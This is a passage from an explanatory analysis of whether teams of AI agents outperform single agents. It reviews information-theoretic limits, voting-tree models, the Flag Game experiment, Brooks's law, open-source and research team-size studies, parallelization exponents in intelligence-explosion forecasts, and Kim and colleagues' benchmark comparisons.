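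Real models don't use their context perfectly, and Tran and Kiela account for this. They write $\tilde{C}_\alpha = T_\alpha(C)$ for the context the agent can effectively use, where $T_\alpha$ deletes, hides or muddles part of the text and $\alpha$ is the amount of damage. More damage can only lower $I(Y;\tilde{C}_\alpha)$. Both $\tilde{C}_\alpha$ and $M$ contain at most as much information about the answer as $C$, but the mathematics doesn't determine which of the two contains more. The workers produce $M$ from the documents themselves, each reading a shorter stretch of text, so $M$ can contain a fact that the single agent overlooked.

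Suppose the answer depends on one line somewhere in 300,000 tokens, and a single agent that reads everything finds that line 70% of the time. A worker with only a quarter of the text finds it 90% of the time and includes it in its summary in 90% of those cases. The line then reaches the orchestrator 81% of the time, so the team does better than the single agent. If the single agent found the line 85% of the time, the team would do worse. Accordingly, Tran and Kiela predict that the single agent's advantage shrinks as its context gets longer or noisier, and that a well-designed team sometimes overtakes it.

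The inequality also ignores the computation needed to work out what the available information implies. The product of two large primes already determines the primes, so a message that names them adds no information, but it can save the recipient an enormous amount of work. The inequality doesn't apply if a worker runs a search or an experiment that the single agent never ran, because $M$ is then no longer a function of $C$.

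### When many weak votes beat one strong agent

A team of agents can still be worth using if the extra agents make up for what is lost through summaries and missed handoffs. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out when this happens in a simple case. A system has to answer a yes-or-no question on a fixed budget. It can use the whole budget on one agent, or divide it among many agents and collect a short vote from each.

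| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $B$ | Total budget in tokens |
| $x$ | Tokens that each voting agent spends on its own work |
| $m$ | Length of a message in tokens |
| $W$ | Context window of the agent that reads the messages |
| $\beta$ | How fast one agent improves with more tokens |
| $\gamma(m)$ | Reliability of a message of length $m$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless |
| $\rho$ | Correlation between the agents' errors |

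The model measures performance as bias, the chance of a right answer minus the chance of a wrong one. An agent that is right 53% of the time has a bias of 0.06. With $x$ tokens, an agent's bias is about $kx^\beta$, where $k$ is a constant.

If one agent reads all the votes, a window of $W$ tokens limits it to $W/m$ votes of $m$ tokens each. This limit is high today. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have a window of 1.05 million tokens, enough for about 500 summaries of 2,000 tokens. But OpenAI doubles the input price for requests above 272,000 tokens, or about 136 summaries. Liu and colleagues use the same reasoning as the data processing inequality to prove that if the window were unlimited, sending everything to one reader would always be at least as good as any other arrangement.

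To get around the limit, they arrange the votes in a tree. Groups of $b$ agents each take a majority vote, groups of $b$ results vote again, and so on to the top. With independent errors and perfect messages, a majority of five multiplies a small bias by 1.875. In general, the multiplier for one layer is

$$\alpha_\rho=\gamma(m)\left(\rho+(1-\rho)\,\frac{b\binom{b-1}{(b-1)/2}}{2^{\,b-1}}\right)$$

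The phase transition in the paper's title occurs at $\alpha_\rho = 1$. If $\alpha_\rho$ is 1 or less, every layer weakens the signal, and a deep enough tree is no more accurate than a coin toss. If it is above 1, accuracy grows with each layer until it reaches a ceiling.

Growth alone doesn't justify the expense, since the single agent also improves with a larger budget. A tree with $N$ voters multiplies their bias by about $N^s$, where

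$$s=\frac{\log\alpha_\rho}{\log b}$$

and spending everything on one agent gives a bias of about $kB^\beta$. On a large enough budget, more agents win if $s > \beta$. The table shows the result for groups of five. The correlations of 0.80 and 0.42 are the ones that Chen measured.

| Error correlation $\rho$ | Message reliability $\gamma$ | Multiplier per layer | Exponent $s$ | Highest accuracy, however deep the tree |
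|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.88 | 0.39 | 100% |
| 0.42 (different models) | 0.9 | 1.36 | 0.19 | 96% |
| 0.80 (copies of one model) | 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.03 | 79% |
| 0.80 (copies of one model) | 0.8 | 0.94 | below 0 | 50% |

This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, $k = 0.02$ and messages of 1,000 tokens. For the second row, Liu and colleagues' formula for the best split gives each voter about 2,800 tokens. Five voters and their messages, which count once for writing and once for reading, use 24,000 tokens. One agent with the same budget is right 52.7% of the time. Five different models do slightly better, at 53.0%, and five copies of one model slightly worse, at 52.3%. With a second layer and 25 different models, the team reaches 54.1%, while a single agent with the same 130,000 tokens reaches 53.2%.

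A majority of $b$ votes never multiplies a small bias by more than $\sqrt{b}$, so $s$ can't exceed one half. If a single agent's $\beta$ is one half or more, meaning that doubling its tokens raises its bias by at least 41%, a tree of votes never gains the growth advantage it needs.

The model is heavily simplified. Its agents all answer the same question and send one yes or no, whereas the workers in a research team do different parts of a job and send paragraphs. It uses a single number to represent all shared errors at every level of the tree. The switch at $\alpha_\rho = 1$ is sharp only for very deep trees. At a multiplier of 0.94, for example, three layers lose just 17% of the bias.

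The evidence is also thin. Liu and colleagues checked the switch with a simulation that obeys the model's own assumptions, so it tests their algebra but not whether language models behave this way. They note that experiments by Kim and colleagues show similar bottlenecks, but did not themselves measure $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\rho$ for any real team and use them to predict its results. For now, the model is most useful for working out which quantity to improve.

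### A peak at sixteen agents

NTT Research, the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, has studied how adding agents affects performance. The company's own account, Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, describes a "threshold" at 16 agents, after which every additional agent costs more and delivers less.

In the underlying experiment, from *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), agents guess which of 28 national flags is hidden. Each agent sees a crop showing one sixteenth of the flag. Agents talk in pairs, name a country with a one-sentence reason, and remember the last eight messages. The experiment used groups of 4 to 128 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the average share of agents with the right answer was highest in groups of 16. The next table shows how the games ended, with ranges because the figures depend on how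 consensus and a split are defined.

| Agents | Agreed on the right flag | Agreed on a wrong flag | Split between two or more flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

The table shows no abrupt change at 16 agents. Groups of 4 agreed on the right flag as often as groups of 16 did. The rate of correct agreement fell by about 12 percentage points between 16 and 128 agents, but this is barely larger than the standard error of the difference. With about 40 games per size, that error is about 11 points if the games are independent. The shift from agreeing on the wrong flag to splitting is much clearer.

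Pavlova and Tanaka attribute that shift to which crops the agents see. Some crops clearly indicate the right flag, some point firmly to a wrong one, and the rest are ambiguous. If a share $a$ of crops points to the wrong flag, the probability that a group of $N$ agents has no such crop is $(1-a)^N$. In one of their settings $a$ is about 0.16, so half of all groups of four have no misleading crop, but only 6% of groups of sixteen do. Larger groups nearly always contain some agents with firm evidence for the right flag and others with firm evidence for a wrong one, and both keep persuading the undecided. The researchers describe the group sizes at which this happens as "crossover estimates, not sharp boundaries". Their model shows a peak in average accuracy, at 32 agents, when they use the mix of crops measured in each game, but no peak when they hold the mix fixed.

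So the study supports the claim that adding agents can stop helping and then start to hurt, but it doesn't support a general threshold. Shaw notes that the number 16 is specific to this task, model and communication design. The study also can't test Liu and colleagues' condition, because the number of rounds grew with the group and the larger groups used far more tokens. The larger groups still did no better, which is a bad sign for this kind of discussion. But no version of the game gave all the crops to one agent, so it can't show how a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens.

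Other parts of the study suggest that much of the loss comes from how agents use what they hear. In groups of eight where every agent saw all the guesses, stronger instructions to rely on other agents' guesses raised average accuracy from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, the strongest version of those instructions worked less well than a milder one because agents relied too much on mistaken partners. In a third setup, a manager that saw no crop made the decision from eight agents' reports. With the same agents reporting, GPT-5.4 as manager was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o about 48%.

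Pavlova and Tanaka argue that a split can be less dangerous than agreement on a wrong answer, because a split group still contains the right answer. A split also gives a supervisor a visible reason to look closer, whereas a wrong consensus looks just like a right one. Larger groups in the game were harder to correct, however. Giving an informative crop to one agent in eight raised average accuracy by 40% in groups of 8 but by only about 17% in groups of 128.

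## What software and research teams show about adding people

Companies and research institutes added people to hard problems long before teams of AI agents existed. Their records show how output changed as groups grew, in projects with two to several thousand contributors.

### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360 in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". He called this an outrageous oversimplification. The rule applies only when the project is already late and its tasks are hard to split. Debugging, for example, is largely sequential, so extra programmers don't shorten it much.

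Brooks gave three causes. Newcomers have to learn the technology, the goals and the plan from colleagues who could otherwise be working on the product. The manager has to divide the work again, which wastes some of what people have already done. And everyone has to keep everyone else informed. If each person's part affects all the others, the number of communication channels among $n$ people is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

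which is 10 for 5 people and 1,225 for 50.

Brooks's own example shows how training new people takes time away from the work. Three people have four months for a job of 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one, so 9 person-months remain with two months to go. The manager hires two more people, and one of the original three spends the third month training them. The other two do 2 person-months of work, which leaves 7. Five trained people can do only 5 of those in the fourth month, so the project still misses its deadline.

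But the new hires haven't yet delayed the project. Without them, the original three people would have finished after five months. With them, the last 7 person-months of work take 1.4 months, so the project ends after 4.4. Hiring delays the project only if redividing the work and the extra testing and communication take more than another 3 person-months. A project with a year left would have much more time to make up for the time spent on training.

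Steve McConnell's *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999) questions the law, but notes that Brooks still stood by it after twenty years, calling it "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth". Managers often ignore the law. In a British study McConnell cites, about half of the managers of runaway projects (those more than 30% over schedule or budget) tried to rescue them by adding staff.

### Conflicting evidence from open-source projects

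Researchers can use open-source software projects to test how team size relates to output, because the projects' history is public. Each commit (a saved set of changes) records its author and date.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They cut each project's history into five-day windows and counted the active developers, $c$, and the commits, $R$, in each window. On average they found

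$$R\sim c^{4/3}$$

so twice as many active developers went with about 2.5 times as many commits.

They proposed two explanations. One is that commits trigger other commits, for example when somebody fixes a bug in a colleague's new code. The other is that a few developers do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Suppose the share of developers with more than $r$ commits falls as $1/r^\mu$. If $\mu$ is below 1, the most productive developers dominate the total, which then grows as $c^{1/\mu}$. For the Apache web server, one of the projects, $\mu$ was about 0.92. That predicts an exponent of 1.09, well short of the 1.5 that Sornette and his colleagues measured, so the most productive developers can't be the whole explanation for Apache.

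Two years later Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer reached the opposite conclusion from 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers. They counted everyone who had committed anything in the previous 295 days as part of the team, because a developer who has been inactive for that long has less than a 10% chance of returning. According to the summary of their results in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), weekly output per member was proportional to team size to the power −0.75 when measured in commits, and to the power −0.86 when measured in characters changed. A team twice as large therefore made only 19% more commits in total and changed only 10% more characters.

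Maillart and Sornette attributed the difference in results to the choice of projects. Most of theirs had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes and his colleagues studied only projects with more than 50. Even in the 2014 data, the exponent fell to about 1 or lower once more than 30 to 50 developers were active.

In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this explanation by applying each method to both sets of projects. The table shows the number of projects whose output grew faster than the team.

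| Method | 2014 projects | 2016 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| 2014 method without its significance filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| 2016 method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| 2016 method without each project's first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The method clearly affected the results more than the projects did. The 2014 method left out every 250-day period in which the slope wasn't significantly different from zero, which removed many of the lowest slopes and raised the average. Early uploads probably distorted the 2016 results, because a founder who publishes months of private work in the first week makes a one-person team look extremely productive.

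Even with both problems corrected and all the projects included, the two methods' results differ by about 49 percentage points. Much of that gap may come from the time windows. The 2014 method counts developers only in windows when they commit something, so a busy week before a release raises both the size of the group and its output. The 2016 method counts someone as a team member for 42 weeks after a single commit, even if it only corrects a typo. Scholtes and his colleagues got similar results after removing people who had committed only once, but that check still included people who had committed twice.

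*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), by a group that includes all three researchers from the 2016 study, avoided several of these problems. It sampled 201 projects across the whole range of team sizes, from 2 to 1,711, and measured size and output over the same 42-week windows. With two measures of collaboration held constant, teams twice as large produced 22% to 30% less per developer but 40% to 56% more in total. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation, and output per developer in small teams varied by a factor of about 10,000.

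The finding that output per developer falls as teams grow is more reliable than the estimate of how fast it falls. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on ten of the projects with four different data-extraction programs, and output per developer fell with team size every time. But in the original data for those ten projects, the number of functions changed per developer scaled as team size to the power −0.52, while with the four programs the exponent was between −0.90 and −0.95. Doubling the team would therefore raise the total number of changed functions by about 39% on the original figure, but by only 4% to 7% on the newer ones.

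Very small teams may be an exception. Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity*, extended the analysis to millions of groups on two platforms. According to Gut and Goldman, they found that output grew faster than the team in GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors, though the effect weakened above ten. They also calculated an effective team size, $2^H$, where

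$$H=-\sum_i f_i\log_2 f_i$$

and $f_i$ is the share of the work that person $i$ does. If one person in a team of five does 80% of the work and the others do 5% each, the effective size is only 2.2. Teams with a small effective size for their headcount were more productive, which suggests that the best small projects resemble one strong developer with helpers.

### Correlation and cause

None of this proves that adding a developer lowers the output of the others. Large projects are often older and have more code that a change might break. Successful projects attract volunteers, which makes large teams look better than they are, and managers add staff to projects in trouble, which makes large teams look worse.

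One likely reason productivity falls in larger teams is that developers spend more time on code somebody else wrote. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) cites this kind of coordination overhead as a partial explanation. Gote and colleagues found that developers who mostly edited other people's code produced much less. When they estimated the effect of team size, they held the share of edits to other people's code constant, which removes part of that effect if larger teams cause more of this editing.

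Controlled experiments can establish cause, but only for much simpler tasks. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), the psychologists Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins had people shout as loudly as they could. Groups of six made 36% as much noise as the sum of their individual shouts. When people shouted alone but believed that five others were shouting with them, they made 74% as much noise as when they knew they were alone. So a good part of the loss came from people trying less hard, and the rest from shouting out of time with one another. Psychologists call the overall decline the Ringelmann effect, after the French engineer who had measured it in physical work such as pulling ropes.

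### Larger teams in research

Research has moved steadily toward teams. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), by Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi, tracked this shift in 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000.

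The citation gap doesn't measure what an additional author contributes. A paper with more authors has more people to present it at conferences, and a large grant may pay for both a large team and a promising project.

Jones offered an explanation for the trend in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything new. People can study longer, or specialize in a narrower field and rely on others for the rest. Jones found signs of both in American patents. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the average team grew by about 17% per decade. On this account, researchers work in teams largely because no one person knows enough anymore, which gives no reason to expect several people with the same knowledge to do better than one.

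Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans looked at the kind of work that teams produce, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They used a disruption score that compares later citations to a paper with later citations to its sources:

$$D=\frac{n_i-n_j}{n_i+n_j+n_k}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_j$ the number that cite both, and $n_k$ the number that cite only the references. A paper scores 1 if all of these later papers cite it and none of its references, and −1 if they all cite both. Across more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, larger teams' work scored lower. The average paper's score fell by 70 percentiles as team size rose from 1 to 50.

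Most of the difference remained when Wu and his colleagues compared the same people in smaller and larger teams, so it is unlikely that large teams simply attract less original researchers. But the type of project may determine the size of the team, as when a physicist joins a team of 50 to build a detector but writes alone about a new idea.

Critics also object that the score can fall simply because a paper lists more references. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 120 cite only its references. The score is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.20. If the paper had listed twice as many references, another 120 papers might count as citing only the references, and 10 of the original 60 might also cite one of the new references. The score would then fall to (50 − 30)/320, or 0.06, although the paper is just as original. *The disruption index suffers from citation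 inflation* (2025), by Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli, makes this argument. In its reanalysis, the negative relation between team size and the score was very small, and it turned positive for papers with eight or more authors.

Missing data can distort the score in the other direction. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as someone cites it, since $n_j$ and $n_k$ are both zero. Vincent Holst and colleagues found many such papers whose references were missing from the database (*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, 2024). If these gaps are more common in older records, they also inflate the scores of single authors, who wrote a larger share of the older papers. The claim that small teams are more disruptive is plausible, but this score is weak evidence for it.

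### The parallelization exponent

Economists summarize the returns to adding researchers in a single number. If $S$ researchers work at the same time, progress per year is proportional to

$$S^\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the parallelization exponent. At $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a hundred times as many researchers make 10 times as much, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ only 4 times as much. Charles Jones, another economist, brought the exponent into growth theory in 1995 to allow for researchers who duplicate one another's work, an effect known as "stepping on toes".

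The software studies imply values for a similar exponent, if we treat code as output:

| Study and measure | Implied exponent | Total output from twice the people |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues, commits | 1.33 | 2.5 times |
| Gote and colleagues, several measures | 0.49 to 0.64 | 1.40 to 1.56 times |
| Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, commits | 0.25 | 1.19 times |
| Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, characters changed | 0.14 | 1.10 times |

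These estimates show how much the answer depends on who counts as a team member and what counts as output. They don't measure research progress, since a team can change a lot of code without discovering anything.

For research itself, the historical record doesn't reveal $\lambda$ directly. New ideas also get harder to find as a field advances, and growth models give this a second exponent, $\beta$. If $A$ is the level of technology, its growth rate is proportional to

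$$S^\lambda A^{-\beta}$$

Growth stays constant when the increase in researchers exactly offsets the increase in difficulty. That happens when

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{\text{growth rate of }A}{\text{growth rate of }S}$$

We can therefore estimate only the ratio of the two exponents from the historical record. Strong returns to adding researchers and rapidly rising difficulty would fit that record as well as weak returns and slowly rising difficulty.

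The ratio is the most important quantity in forecasts of automated AI research. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI, using a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, so $S$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, progress keeps accelerating, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion. If $\lambda$ is smaller, progress slows down.

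Such forecasts usually assume that $\lambda$ stays the same however many researchers there are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools, such as simulators that let engineers test many changes in parallel, raise this ceiling.

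In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than their number but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell has no measurement of the ceiling's rate of increase and says researchers have barely studied it.

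### More speed or more intelligence

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist and writer Ramez Naam makes the most detailed recent case for expecting little from large numbers of agents. He argues that more agents mostly add speed, because they can work on many problems at once. They add much less intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop. He finds that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains, and that the gap reaches orders of magnitude if the curves are extended to a billion agents.

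According to Naam's figures, OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. If tokens measured AI labor and experiments measured research output, the exponent would be roughly 0.1. This is probably too low an estimate of $\lambda$, because chips may have limited the number of experiments, and the researchers may have run better experiments instead of more.

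The strongest opposing argument starts from the large number of copies that AI companies could run. The table shows how much faster research would go if the exponent stayed constant, an assumption Trammell doubts.

| Exponent $\lambda$ | 100 times as many researchers | A million times | A billion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as fast | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 63 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |

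Even at $\lambda = 0.3$, a million times as many researchers would do a year's work in about six days. If the work is AI research, that speed would soon produce a more intelligent model. Naam replies that improving AI has diminishing returns at every step. In an earlier essay, he tentatively estimated that the feedback loop is roughly five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

A low $\lambda$ doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. Suppose AI algorithms have improved 1.2 times as fast as the research effort behind them has grown. Then $\lambda/\beta$ is 1.2 for human researchers, which is above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. If $\lambda$ is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same history implies that $\beta$ is 0.25 instead of 0.42, so the ratio is still 1.2. An explosion would still happen, but more slowly.

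The ratio does change if copies of an AI model parallelize worse than people do. With $\lambda = 0.5$ for the human researchers who produced the historical record, $\beta$ is 0.42. If $\lambda$ is only 0.3 for AI copies, their ratio is 0.72 and progress slows. If it is 0.6, the ratio is 1.44 and progress accelerates more sharply than the human record suggests. So Naam's evidence counts against an explosion to the extent that it shows agents parallelizing worse than human researchers, but most experiments with agents don't include a human comparison.

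OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, which many people credit to a large swarm, is the obvious counterexample to Naam. But one result can't be used to estimate an exponent, because that would require runs with different numbers of agents. Trammell proposes an experiment of that kind, in which researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measure progress over a fixed period. Naam agrees that there is less experimental data than anyone would like. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, adds that the question may not matter much while the underlying models keep improving so quickly.

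### What carries over to AI agents

Adding AI agents largely eliminates the training time that Brooks described for new programmers. A new copy of a model starts with the same abilities as the existing copies, and nobody has to recruit it. But it has no information about the project until it receives some context, even about code that another copy of the same model wrote an hour earlier.

Unlike people, agents can copy one agent's entire history into another, so nothing gets lost in a summary. At Anthropic's price for stored text, giving 50 agents a shared history of 300,000 tokens costs about $3 each time all 50 take a step, as long as the text remains in storage. But identical histories remove some of the variety that was a reason for having several agents.

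The communication channels Brooks counted multiply as quickly among agents as among people, although agents read each message much faster. An orchestrator reduces the channels in a group of 50 from 1,225 to 49, as a human manager does, and passes on only the information it selects as relevant to each worker.

The burden of knowledge gives AI developers less reason to build teams than it gives human researchers. A single model has trained on biology, law and programming, so it doesn't need a separate agent for each. The long rise of human research teams is therefore poor evidence that a team of identical agents will outperform one agent. An agent may still have to share its work if a project contains more material than fits in its context window.

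The advantage that Sornette and colleagues attribute to exceptional individuals doesn't carry over to identical copies either. A larger group of people is more likely to include somebody brilliant, but the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first and adds only another attempt. Being identical also means that copies don't get worse as their number grows, whereas a company that expands quickly may have to hire people less able than those it already has, which lowers $\lambda$ for human teams.

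Some of the loss in human groups comes from people making less effort, as in the shouting experiment, and there is no obvious reason for a model to do the same when other copies are working. Trammell adds that AIs doing research presumably won't leave to start competing companies. He also expects copies to share code and experiment logs without years of education, and thinks this could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together productively.

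He considers the similarity of the copies a severe limitation for now. In his example, one Einstein working with one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred copies of Einstein. Companies could eventually train copies to differ from one another more than people do, since a neural network is easier to change than a brain.

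## Experiments that give one agent and a team the same budget

An AI developer, unlike a company, can run the same worker on the same task twice, once alone and once in a team. Several experiments from late 2025 and 2026 do this while trying to hold the budget fixed. Their conclusions seem to conflict, partly because the definitions of "the same budget" and "one agent" differ between experiments.

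### Five arrangements on six sets of tasks

Kim and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments and first released the results in December 2025. They tested all five of their arrangements, from a single agent to a team with an orchestrator and messages between workers. Most teams had three workers. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 configurations.

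Finance-Agent contains questions for an entry-level financial analyst. BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers an agent has to piece together from several websites. In Workbench, agents do office chores such as managing email and calendars, and in PlanCraft they craft items in the game Minecraft. In SWE-bench Verified, they fix real software bugs, and in Terminal-Bench they do tasks on a computer's command line. The table shows average success rates for four of the arrangements.

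| Task set | One agent | Independent agents | Team under an orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% |
| Finance-Agent | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| PlanCraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Workbench | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |

The largest gain was on the finance questions, where the orchestrator's team did 80.8% better than one agent in relative terms. The largest loss was on PlanCraft, where independent agents did 70.0% worse. Across all task sets and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

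A finance question often splits into parts that don't affect one another. One agent can read company filings while another looks at news coverage and a third works out the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, however, every crafting step uses up materials and changes what the agent can make next, so a worker can't plan its part without knowing what the others have done. Amdahl's law predicts that extra agents save no time on such a task, but in this experiment they also lowered the success rate. The researchers attribute this to messages using up budget the agents needed to track the inventory.

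Each task set also has a complexity score, but the score is based partly on how badly teams did, so it can't independently explain the results. It wouldn't explain the difference between Finance-Agent and PlanCraft anyway, because their scores are nearly the same (0.407 and 0.419). Whether the work can be divided seems to matter much more than how complex it is.

### How equal the budgets were

According to the main text, the single agent and the teams had the same maximum number of steps, and all systems used the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. The appendix gives different step limits: 10 for the single agent, 27 for three peers who each had three rounds of three steps, and 45 for three workers under an orchestrator.

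The measured results also suggest that the teams used more tokens. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average, independent agents 11.4, peers 26.1 and the orchestrator's team 27.7. The orchestrator's team succeeded about as often as the single agent (46.3% against 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps both used the same number of reasoning tokens, and the team's extra tokens went to messages and repeated reading.

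The teams' larger budgets make their losses more convincing than their gains. On PlanCraft, teams did much worse than the single agent even though they had more steps. On the finance questions, some of the 80.8% gain may have come from the larger budget alone.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 results. In that equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

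$$0.040-0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at $P = 0.17$, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. A plausible reason is that a single agent that already succeeds often leaves little to gain, while the cost of coordination stays the same.

The threshold's location is quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

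The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. Results on the same task set resemble one another, so 260 configurations provide less evidence than 260 unrelated experiments would. When the researchers account for this, the p-value of the −0.236 coefficient (the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were none) rises from 0.004 to 0.105. They say saturation holds up under the stricter test, but the coefficient that remains significant is the one for single-agent success by itself. That coefficient is positive, which shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams. With only six task sets, though, the test could easily miss a real threshold.

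The individual results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are better evidence, even though the final equation was fitted to them too. The published table has 18 model and task-set pairs. In the nine pairs where the single agent scored 45% or more, the four team arrangements scored an average of 14 percentage points lower than the single agent, and their average was lower in every pair. In the other nine, they scored an average of 7 points higher, but their average was still lower in three pairs. So the harm above the 45% threshold is clearer than the benefit below it.

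Both differences are probably exaggerated. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so one task is worth 5 points, and a model that was lucky as a single agent is more likely to be placed in the upper group. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that the threshold was right in 94% of cases on these two task sets. They call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

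### What "17.2 times" measures

One of the study's safety results concerns error amplification, which Kim and colleagues describe in a blog post for Google as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result. They report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and teams with a central orchestrator by a factor of 4.4, because the orchestrator checks the workers' output before combining it.

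The paper has two measures with this name. The simpler one compares how often the team and the single agent fail at the whole task:

$$A_{\text{task}}=\frac{\text{team's failure rate}}{\text{single agent's failure rate}}$$

The single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, independent agents 63.0% and the orchestrator's team 53.7%. Independent agents therefore failed 1.18 times as often as the single agent, and the orchestrator's team 1.01 times as often. This ratio could not exceed 1.87 here, because no system can fail more than 100% of the time.

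The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the other measure, which the researchers calculate from execution traces (step-by-step records of each run) and scale so that the single agent scores 1. On this measure, peers score 7.8 and the orchestrator with peer messages scores 5.1. A user of independent agents should therefore expect many more uncorrected errors in the traces, but only about 18% more failed tasks.

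Checking still reduced some kinds of error. A single agent left out facts it had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and a team of independent agents did so in 24.1%, compared with 8.3% for a team under an orchestrator. When agents under an orchestrator could also message each other, misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% with the orchestrator alone.

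In the regression that controlled for the other measures, error amplification by itself had no detectable effect on success. It had a small negative effect on tasks where single agents do well, and that effect held under the stricter test. The result supports central checking when workers' output goes straight into a final product, but it doesn't show that checking makes a team four times as reliable.

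### Choosing the best arrangement

The fitted equation identifies the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model that uses only the AI's general capability. But on held-back results, the equation predicts only 37.3% of the variation in success rates (a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373). Its typical error is still 79% as large as the error from always predicting the average.

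The two figures are compatible because choosing an arrangement requires only ranking the options correctly. An equation can rank a single agent first on every PlanCraft configuration and still be far off in predicting its success rate.

The 87% also comes from fairly easy predictions. The researchers held out individual configurations, so the equation had usually been fitted to other models' results on the same task set. A much simpler rule, choosing whatever worked best for other models on those tasks, might do nearly as well. The researchers found it hard to predict success rates on a task set that wasn't used to fit the equation.

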